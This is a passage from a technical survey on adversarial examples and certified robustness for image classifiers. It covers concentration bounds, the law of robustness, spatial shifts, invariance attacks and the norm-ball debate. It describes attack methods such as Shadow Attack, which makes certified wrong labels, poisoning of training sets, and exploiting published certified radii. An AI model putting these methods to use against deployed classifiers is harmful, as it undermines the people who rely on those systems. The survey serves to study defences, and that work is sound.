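3. Set b = A + t. Because (A + t)² ≤ 2A² + 2t², that share is at most exp(−b²/d) · exp(2A²/d), which equals exp(−b²/d) / μ(S).

If b is smaller than A, the lemma's lower bound is zero or negative, so there is nothing to prove.

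Here is the number of changes that the lemma needs to bring 99% of inputs to an error:

| Independent positions | Error rate | Changes needed | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 1% | 85 | 11% |
| 784 | one in a million | 121 | 15% |
| 150,528 | 1% | 1,178 | 0.8% |
| 150,528 | one in a million | 1,666 | 1.1% |

Cutting the classifier's error rate by a factor of 10,000 increases the distance by only about 40%. The distance grows with √d, so it becomes a smaller share of the input as d increases. For fair bits, the true figure in the first row can be as low as 65, as in the opening example, so the lemma's bound is close to the best possible.

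### The argument and its premises

Mahloujifar and colleagues' argument that adversarial examples are inevitable has three premises:

1. The inputs come from a distribution that is concentrated in the chosen distance.
2. Every possible input has a correct answer, and the classifier gets a fixed share of random inputs wrong.
3. The attacker can change any b positions to any values that occur in the distribution.

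Suppose that, for any set containing at least half of the probability, all but a share α of inputs lie within distance b of the set. Suppose also that the classifier's error rate is above α. Then more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. Otherwise, the inputs farther than b from every error would have a probability of at least half, and all but a share α of inputs would lie within b of one of them. Since errors make up more than α, at least one error would be among those nearby inputs, which is a contradiction. The first premise also applies to the set of inputs within b of an error, so all but a share α of inputs lie within 2b of an error. This premise holds for inputs with independent positions, and also for points on a sphere, Gaussian noise and random orderings of a list, each with a suitable distance.

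### Errors and changes of answer

A certificate is about the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, which can differ from the distance to the nearest error used in this argument. A classifier that always answers "3" makes many errors, but it is robust everywhere because its answer never changes. A perfect classifier makes no errors, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but its answer must still change somewhere.

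Mahloujifar and colleagues prove a second version of the result, for changes in the classifier's answer, which does limit certificates. Suppose that the inputs have 784 independent pixels and that the classifier gives each of ten answers equally often. The answers can be split into two groups of five, each with probability 1/2. By the lemma, at most a fraction 2 · exp(−b²/784) of inputs are more than b pixel changes from the first group, and likewise for the second. For b = 69, these two fractions add up to less than 1%, so at least 99% of inputs can move to the other group with at most 69 pixel changes. A certified radius of 69 pixels can therefore be correct for at most 1% of inputs.

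This limit is far above what anyone has certified. FocusBranch handles up to six changed pixels on images of this size, and Lee and colleagues certified an average radius of 3.46 with random replacement. Concentration would not explain why these radii are so small, even if the pixels in real digits were independent.

### Lp distances

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, studied images as points in a cube, with every value between 0 and 1. Their theorems cover changes of answer, so they apply even to perfect classifiers. They replace the independence assumption with a limit U on how densely a class can fill any part of the cube, where U = 1 means that the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to a class, a random member of that class is either misclassified or within L2 distance ε of a different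 answer, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

This version uses the corrected exponent from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026).

For U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.3% in any dimension. Two random points in the cube are typically about 11 apart with 784 values and 158 apart with 150,528. The distance to a different answer is therefore a small fraction of the distance between images.

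The theorem is much weaker for L-infinity distance. For example, a classifier might check only whether the first pixel is brighter than 0.5. For 80% of evenly spread inputs, that pixel is more than 0.1 away from the threshold, so the classifier is robust on those inputs at an L-infinity radius of 0.1, whatever the dimension. No theorem about all classifiers can rule out this robustness, and Shafahi and colleagues note that their bound is nearly tight for this reason.

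### Finding the nearby error

These theorems show that an error exists nearby, but an attacker also has to find it. Szegedy and colleagues' experiments with noise showed that random changes rarely work. Classifiers could be safe in practice if the search were hard enough.

This hope fails for independent positions and Hamming distance. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gives a polynomial-time attack that changes on the order of √d positions, provided that the classifier's error rate is not too small. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) extends this to much smaller error rates. Its algorithm reaches an error from all but a share δ of inputs with on the order of √(d · ln(1/(μ(S)δ))) changes, which matches Talagrand's lemma up to a constant factor.

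The algorithm goes through the positions in order. At each one, it estimates how much a different value would raise the probability of ending in an error if the remaining positions were random. It changes the value only if the increase is large enough. Most of the random completions it tests are far from the original input. Etesami and colleagues prove that an algorithm that tests only nearby inputs can need exponentially many tests. The attacker must be able to sample from the input distribution and recognise an error.

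The independence assumption is more realistic for training sets, whose examples are often drawn independently. Each training example then counts as one position. Suppose a deterministic training method, run on random sets of 50,000 examples, produces a classifier that gets a particular image wrong in 1% of cases. By Talagrand's lemma, an attacker can raise this to 99% by replacing at most 679 of the examples with other correctly labelled ones. A certificate for the finished classifier does not protect against this attack.

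### Measuring concentration in real images

The pixels of a photograph are far from independent. In the most extreme case, where every pixel is a copy of a single random bit, only all-black and all-white images can occur, and a majority vote over 784 pixels classifies both correctly within Hamming radius 391. Real images lie between this case and full independence, so their concentration has to be measured.

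Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, looked for sets that contain a given share of images but have few other images nearby. For L-infinity distance, they drew boxes around dense clusters of images and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. If such a set exists, then apart from sampling uncertainty, concentration alone cannot force a classifier with the same error rate to be less robust than one that errs only on that set.

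On MNIST with radius 0.3, the best error region found contained 1.35% of the images, and 8.28% were within that distance of it. A standard adversarially trained network came close to this, getting 1.20% of unaltered images wrong and 10.70% under attack. On CIFAR-10 with radius 8/255, the best region contained 14.22% of the images, and 29.21% were within that distance. The comparable network had error rates of 12.70% and 52.96%, leaving a much larger gap between the network and the region than on MNIST.

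Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found better regions by searching among half-spaces. For Gaussian data, expanding a half-space by a given L2 distance adds the least probability of any set that starts with the same probability. For CIFAR-10, the share of images farther than 8/255 from the region rose from about 82% to more than 93%. Concentration therefore accounts for less than 7 percentage points of failures at that error rate, while the best networks fail on about 26% of images under attack.

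These measurements rule out concentration as the main reason for the low robustness on CIFAR-10. They show that a classifier's errors could be far from most images, but they do not show how to build such a classifier, and training may never produce one.

### Does higher resolution make networks fragile?

Shafahi and colleagues separated dimension from image content by replacing each MNIST pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that the L2 distance needed to fool every classifier then grows by a factor of b. The proof works because a classifier for large images can classify small ones after enlarging them, and a classifier for small images can classify large ones after averaging each block. The L2 norm of the images also grows by a factor of b, so higher dimension alone doesn't make classifiers easier to fool relative to that norm. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 classifiers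 were much easier to fool than classifiers for 56 × 56 MNIST images, although both kinds of image have about 3,100 values. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this with photographs and AI-generated pictures, estimating how much of the cube each class fills by drawing a box around its images. For pictures of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, the average box had a volume of about exp(−0.80 × 3,072). A class confined to such a box must have U of at least exp(2,458), so Shafahi and colleagues' bound is uninformative until ε reaches about 28, roughly half the length of the cube's diagonal. At 96 × 96 pixels, ε must reach about 160, when the diagonal is 166. The estimates rely on altered copies of only 300 original images per class, so the true boxes are probably larger. But U would have to be smaller by a factor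 with hundreds of digits before the theorem could apply at the radii that researchers test.

Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is confined to an exponentially small volume. The measurements suggest that image classes meet this condition. This condition alone is not sufficient, because the classes must also be far enough apart.

In the main experiment, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 16 networks on each of three datasets at each of four resolutions and attacked them all. For the most robust network at each resolution, they recorded the mean squared change per value at which the attack succeeded on 90% of correctly classified images. This change fell by a factor of about 6 for food photographs and more than 20 for AI-generated images as resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. They conclude that adversarial examples become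 easier to make as dimension increases.

That conclusion depends on averaging over the values. The larger images have 39 times as many values, so the total L2 change rose, from about 2.0 to 5.2 for the food photographs and from 0.9 to 1.2 for the generated images. An L2 certificate of a given radius therefore did not become harder to achieve. But if the extra pixels had been copies of existing ones, the L2 distance could have grown by a factor of 6.25. The actual increases were much smaller, perhaps because the networks relied on fine details that appear only at high resolution.

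Other recent work looks for the cause in the networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) studies untrained convolutional networks with random weights. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) focuses on the dimension of a network's "perceptual manifold", roughly the set of inputs that the network assigns to a class, and reports that this dimension correlates directly with robustness. Training can reduce this dimension but not the number of pixels.

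### The universal law of robustness

A separate limit concerns the size of the network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with p parameters that fits n training examples with d input values each. If the labels contain noise and the model fits them more closely than the noise level, then its Lipschitz constant in L2 distance is at least on the order of

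√(nd / p).

The formula omits logarithmic factors and a factor for how far below the noise level the model fits. It also assumes inputs are scaled so that typical distances between them are about 1. Ignoring constant factors, a model with one parameter per example has a Lipschitz constant of at least √d, which is 28 for MNIST. A Lipschitz constant near 1 requires about nd parameters, d times as many.

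The proof applies concentration to one function at a time. Suppose the labels are random, each −1 or 1.

1. A function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant on concentrated data. It can output 1 on a large share of inputs or −1 on a large share, but not both. For at least one of the two labels, the probability of a matching output is at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. Both labels occur many times among the n examples, so the probability that the function fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
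3. A model with p parameters of limited size can represent about exp(p) functions that differ noticeably. The probability that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L².

The law is close to the best possible. A model that stores all n examples and adds a smooth bump of the right sign around each one needs n(d + 1) parameters and has a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with d.

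The limit depends on each of its assumptions. Without noise, the right answer might be a simple smooth function that needs few parameters. A model can also avoid the limit by stopping training before it fits the noise. Training a large network and then compressing it does not help much, because nearly the same law applies to the smaller network. For data that is not concentrated, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists later versions of the law for other training losses. It also lists a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of order n^(1/d) for any bounded data. With MNIST's 60,000 images and 784 pixels, that bound is 1.01, so it has almost no effect.

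Bubeck and Sellke also compare the law with experiments, in a discussion they call highly speculative. For MNIST, they use an effective dimension of 15 to 150 instead of the number of pixels, and the law then requires one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at three million. For ImageNet, they estimate that a robust model needs at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. The largest LipNeXt model has two billion, so it is too small by this estimate.

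Model size is a less likely explanation for CIFAR-10. Its 50,000 training images have 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million even without reducing the dimension, and the largest LipNeXt model has 512 million parameters. With four million generated images added, nd is about 12 billion at full dimension, but only about 113 million at the effective dimension of 28 that Prach and Lampert estimated. These comparisons are rough because the law omits constant factors, but they are consistent with the small gain in certified accuracy from doubling LipNeXt's size.

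## What a certified ball leaves out

A certificate can fail to protect a user even if the proof, code and arithmetic are correct. The ball may leave out changes that people barely notice, or include changes that alter the input's meaning enough that the answer should change. The network may also be wrong at the centre of the ball, in which case it gives the same wrong answer throughout.

### Small movements are large distances

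Suppose a handwritten 1 is a white stroke on a black background, 20 pixels tall and three wide. Moving it one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels black at its left edge and 20 pixels white at its right. A person sees the same digit, but the Hamming distance is 40, the L2 distance is √40, or about 6.3, and the L-infinity distance is 1. Leino and colleagues certified MNIST digits at an L2 radius of 1.58, and FocusBranch handles up to six changed pixels, so neither certificate covers the shift.

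The same is true of photographs. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) compared every CIFAR-10 test image with a scaled, rotated and shifted copy, and found no pair whose distance was within the usual Lp limits.

Networks often misclassify images that have been rotated or shifted. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width. They tried 775 combinations on each image and counted the image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. They also found that robustness to small pixel changes does not imply robustness to rotations and shifts.

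Movements much less noticeable than a 30° rotation can also change a model's output. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated a slight turn of the camera by moving the crop of a larger photograph by one pixel, which removes one column of pixels and adds a new one on the other side. For 6.6% of ImageNet images, at least one such shift changed the label from DINOv2, a large vision model. They also used the model's internal description of each image to find the most similar image in the same class, and shifting the crop changed the match for 38% of images.

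### Certifying the movement instead

A certifier can handle rotations, which do not form an Lp ball, by bounding the angle instead of the pixels. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino et al., 2023) cites several methods of this kind. One approach divides the range of angles into short intervals, computes the lowest and highest brightness each pixel can have within an interval, and passes the resulting box to bound propagation. Shifts by whole pixels are easier to certify. An image that can move up to three pixels in each direction has only 49 versions, so robustness to these shifts can be checked by running the network on all of them.

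These certificates still assume a precise model of the movement. A rotation moves most pixels to positions between grid points, so the program has to interpolate and fill the empty corners. A proof that assumes one interpolation rule and black corners may not hold for images from a real camera. The proof also doesn't cover a rotation combined with a small change to the pixels. Engstrom and colleagues found that combining the two attacks reduces accuracy more than either does alone.

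Some networks by design give the same answer when an image shifts by whole pixels and the columns that leave one side return on the other. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) tested a vision transformer of this type. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 81.3%, and no such shift could lower it. Allowing half-pixel shifts as well lowered its worst-case accuracy to 78.2%. When a real camera moves, the lost columns don't return on the other side. Shifman and Weiss tested another network with a guarantee for wrap-around shifts, and realistic one-pixel shifts still changed its label for 2.7% of images and its most similar image for about 10%.

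Shifman and Weiss propose a different remedy, which scores every possible crop of the image by a fixed rule and classifies only the highest-scoring one. If the same crop wins before and after a shift, the network receives identical pixels and must give the same answer. They prove a lower bound on how often this happens, assuming that the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere in the image. The bound is an average over images, so it does not certify any particular one. The method reduced the share of images for which a one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label from 6.6% to 1.3%, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

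### A ball that contains another digit

At an L-infinity radius of 0.4, an attacker can dim a white stroke to a brightness of 0.6 and draw a new stroke at 0.4 on a black background. These changes can often turn one digit into another, but a network certified at this radius must still return the original label.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call such inputs invariance adversarial examples, because the correct answer changes but the network's answer does not. Their program took an MNIST test digit and searched the training set for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then altered the test digit to resemble this target as closely as the radius allowed. A Hamming version changed only the groups of pixels that seemed to matter, an average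 of 26 pixels in the successful cases. One team member also altered digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on the same new digit:

| Distance and radius | Made by | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
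| Hamming, no fixed radius | program | 55% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | program | 21% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | program | 37% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | hand | 88% |

People had no trouble with the unaltered digits. All of them gave the same label to 98 out of 100.

The team then tested a network trained with a mix of interval and linear bounds, which had a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the 100 program-made images at this radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human label only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with the human label 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof behind the 87% is correct, but it shows only that the network keeps the original label, which is no longer correct for many images in the ball.

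Undefended networks did better on this test than networks built for robustness. Among the program-generated images at radius 0.4 that changed people's answers, an undefended network agreed with the new human label on 51%, compared with 8% for one of the robust networks. Training against larger L-infinity changes also lowered agreement with people.

A network can be this insensitive and still classify the test set well. Yang and colleagues' measurements of the gaps between classes help to explain why, because they cover only images in the dataset. MNIST contains few digits with faint extra strokes, so a network can ignore such strokes without losing accuracy. It can also rely on clues that happen to work in the dataset. For example, Tramèr and colleagues note that the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and remains one under changes of 0.4, but it is weak evidence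 that a person would read the image as an 8.

For photographs, commonly used radii are probably small enough to avoid most of this problem. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which L-infinity changes of 25/255, about three times the usual test radius of 8/255, reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. In one of their ImageNet examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an L2 change of 19, far beyond the radii of about 2 that smoothing certifies. Small objects are an exception, because covering one takes a much smaller change.

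Text has no such safe range. If each word is a position, deleting "not" from "the film was not good" is one edit, and it reverses the meaning. With characters as positions, "the bridge is now safe" and "the bridge is not safe" differ by one substitution. By the disjointness lemma, a classifier with a certified radius of one edit or more at either sentence in such a pair gives both the same label. Since the correct labels differ, it mislabels at least one of them.

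### Why no simple distance fits

A better distance would solve both problems, but finding one is hard. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgement if, for every input, all inputs of the same class are closer to it than any input of another class. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as classifying perfectly:

- Given an aligned distance, keep one labelled example of each class and assign every new input to the class of the nearest example. The example of the right class is always the nearest, so this classifier makes no errors.
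- Given a perfect classifier, define the distance between two inputs as 0 if they have the same class and 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned.

For any other distance, some input x is closer to a member of another class than to some member of its own class. A radius too small to include the member of the other class also leaves out the member of x's own class, so the network may misclassify the latter. A radius large enough to include the member of the other class forces the network to misclassify it. The best compromise also differs between inputs. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, which makes it difficult to choose one radius for a whole dataset.

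Mangal and colleagues consider using a second neural network to test whether two images look alike. They object that an attacker could fool both networks at once, so a certificate based on the second network's output would be unsound.

### Strong certificates for wrong answers

Certificates cover wrong answers as well as right ones, and an attacker can exploit this. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) searched for images that look natural but get a wrong label with a large certified radius. Their Shadow Attack penalizes changes that are rough, shift the overall colour balance or affect red, green and blue differently, but it doesn't limit the Lp size of the change. The resulting changes are mostly smooth lightening and darkening, which can add up to a large distance without looking suspicious.

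To get large radii from randomized smoothing, they made the base classifier choose the wrong class on as many of 400 noisy copies as possible. These are the average certified L2 radii:

| Dataset | σ | Natural images | Altered images with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
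| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, a user who trusted only answers with large radii would have favoured the altered images. The attack was weaker on ImageNet at the two higher noise levels, perhaps partly because Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes.

They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with the same mix of interval and linear bounds as the MNIST network above. At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the smaller networks certified the correct answer for 28% of natural images on average and a wrong answer for 33% of the altered ones.

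These certificates are true, unlike the false ones that rounding can cause. Each one covers the ball around the altered image, and the original image lies outside that ball. If the original has a certified radius of 0.47 and the altered copy has a radius of 0.65, the disjointness lemma implies that the two images are more than 1.12 apart.

A certificate for an image received in use therefore supports only a conditional conclusion. Mangal and colleagues prove that if the certificate holds at radius ε and the attacker moved the image by at most ε, the network would have given the original image the same answer. The Shadow Attack moves the image by more than ε, and the defender cannot tell this from the certificate. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) reports that published radii can also help an attacker. No adversarial example lies inside the certified ball, so the attacker can skip that region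 when searching. An attack that used certificates in this way found smaller adversarial examples than comparable attacks 74% more often.

### From test images to images in use

Certified accuracy is a measurement on a test set. Mangal and colleagues set out when it also limits the damage an attacker can do. Suppose that

1. inputs in use come from the same source as the test set, before any attack,
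2. the attacker changes each of them by at most ε, and
3. no such change alters the correct answer.

Then accuracy under any attack is at least the true certified accuracy for that source. If the network classifies an input correctly and certifiably, its answer stays the same under attack (condition 2) and is still correct (condition 3).

Certified accuracy on a test set is only an estimate of the true certified accuracy, but this is a minor problem. If a network has a certified accuracy of 60% on 10,000 randomly chosen test images, Hoeffding's inequality implies, with 99.9% confidence, that the true figure is at least 58.1%.

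The first condition matters more. If one input in ten comes from a different source, such as a new camera or a different country, the guarantee drops from 60% to 54%, because the network could be wrong on all of those inputs. If every input comes from a new source, the guarantee drops to 0%.

An attacker who can choose the input may not need to alter it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Training for certificates can make a system easier to attack in this way. The standard CIFAR-10 network trained for certificates at 8/255 misclassifies 43% of unaltered images, so the attack would need 2.3 attempts on average, compared with 20 against an ordinary network with 95% accuracy.

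### Almost all of the ball

Local robustness is a worst-case property, since a single input in the ball with a different answer breaks it. Probabilistic robustness is weaker because it allows a different answer on a small share κ of the ball, under the definition that *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) compares with several others.

In high dimensions, a classifier can be probabilistically robust for any practical κ on a ball that no sound certifier can certify. For example, if a linear classifier has 3,072 input values, an L2 ball of radius ε can be centred on an input that is ε/2 from the decision boundary. The part of the ball beyond the boundary fits inside a smaller ball of radius √0.75 · ε, which has 0.75¹⁵³⁶ of the original's volume, so less than one part in 10¹⁹¹ of the original ball is classified differently. Random sampling would almost certainly miss that part, but a single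 step straight towards the boundary could reach it.

Sampling can't close this gap. If 10,000 random points in a ball all get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident that at most 0.07% of the ball gets a different one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) similarly notes that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails once in a billion cases.

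The property a user needs depends on where the changes come from. Random sensor noise isn't aimed at the one bad direction, but an attacker looks for it. Michaeli and Soudry report results for an ordinary small vision transformer with 70.4% accuracy on ImageNet. A random shift left its answer unchanged for 83.7% of images, but its accuracy fell to 50.9% when an attacker could choose the shift.

Probabilistic robustness also has two practical drawbacks, according to Mu and Lim. Someone has to justify the choice of κ, and estimating the share from samples adds a second tolerance, for the chance that the estimate is wrong. Randomized smoothing differs from probabilistic robustness because its certificates cover every point of the ball.

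### The dispute over norm balls

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that research on small Lp changes had little to do with security. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could notice, and found none. Spammers design images from scratch, malware authors can rewrite their code in any way that preserves its function, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

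They also tested the leading MNIST defence of the time, which nobody had broken within its L-infinity radius of 0.3. Altering only the background pixels around each digit reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image also worked. This attack typically took six attempts and required no knowledge of the network.

One member of the team, Ian Goodfellow, disagreed with the others' claim that a classifier with more errors overall should be easier to attack. He replied that what matters is how easily an attacker can find the errors, and that a defence can be worth using even if it lowers ordinary accuracy, if attacks are common enough. One defence trained against small L-infinity changes broke even when 7.1% of inputs were under attack.

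Defenders of norm balls accept that the balls don't match real threats. Carlini and colleagues value them because they are exact. Anyone can measure whether a proposed counterexample lies within the radius, so a claim of robustness can be refuted, and two networks tested at the same radius can be compared directly. A claim that a network is "robust to any change that preserves the meaning" has neither advantage, because people would have to judge every counterexample.

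Carlini et al. and Mangal et al. also see robustness in a small ball as a minimum requirement, because a network that fails there almost certainly fails against a realistic attacker, who has more options. This argument is convincing if the attacker can make every change in the ball, as when uploading an image file. It is weaker if the attacker has to put a sticker on a road sign and can't control individual pixels, or is modifying malware that stops working if certain bytes change. The ball also has to be small enough that the correct answer is the same throughout, which was not true of the MNIST digits at radius 0.4.

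The two sides also disagree about whether improving robustness within norm balls improves robustness to other changes. Mangal and colleagues cite studies in which training for Lp robustness did so. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that the best Lp defences did not generalize to other kinds of attack, and Engstrom and colleagues found that robustness to pixel changes was largely unrelated to robustness to rotations.
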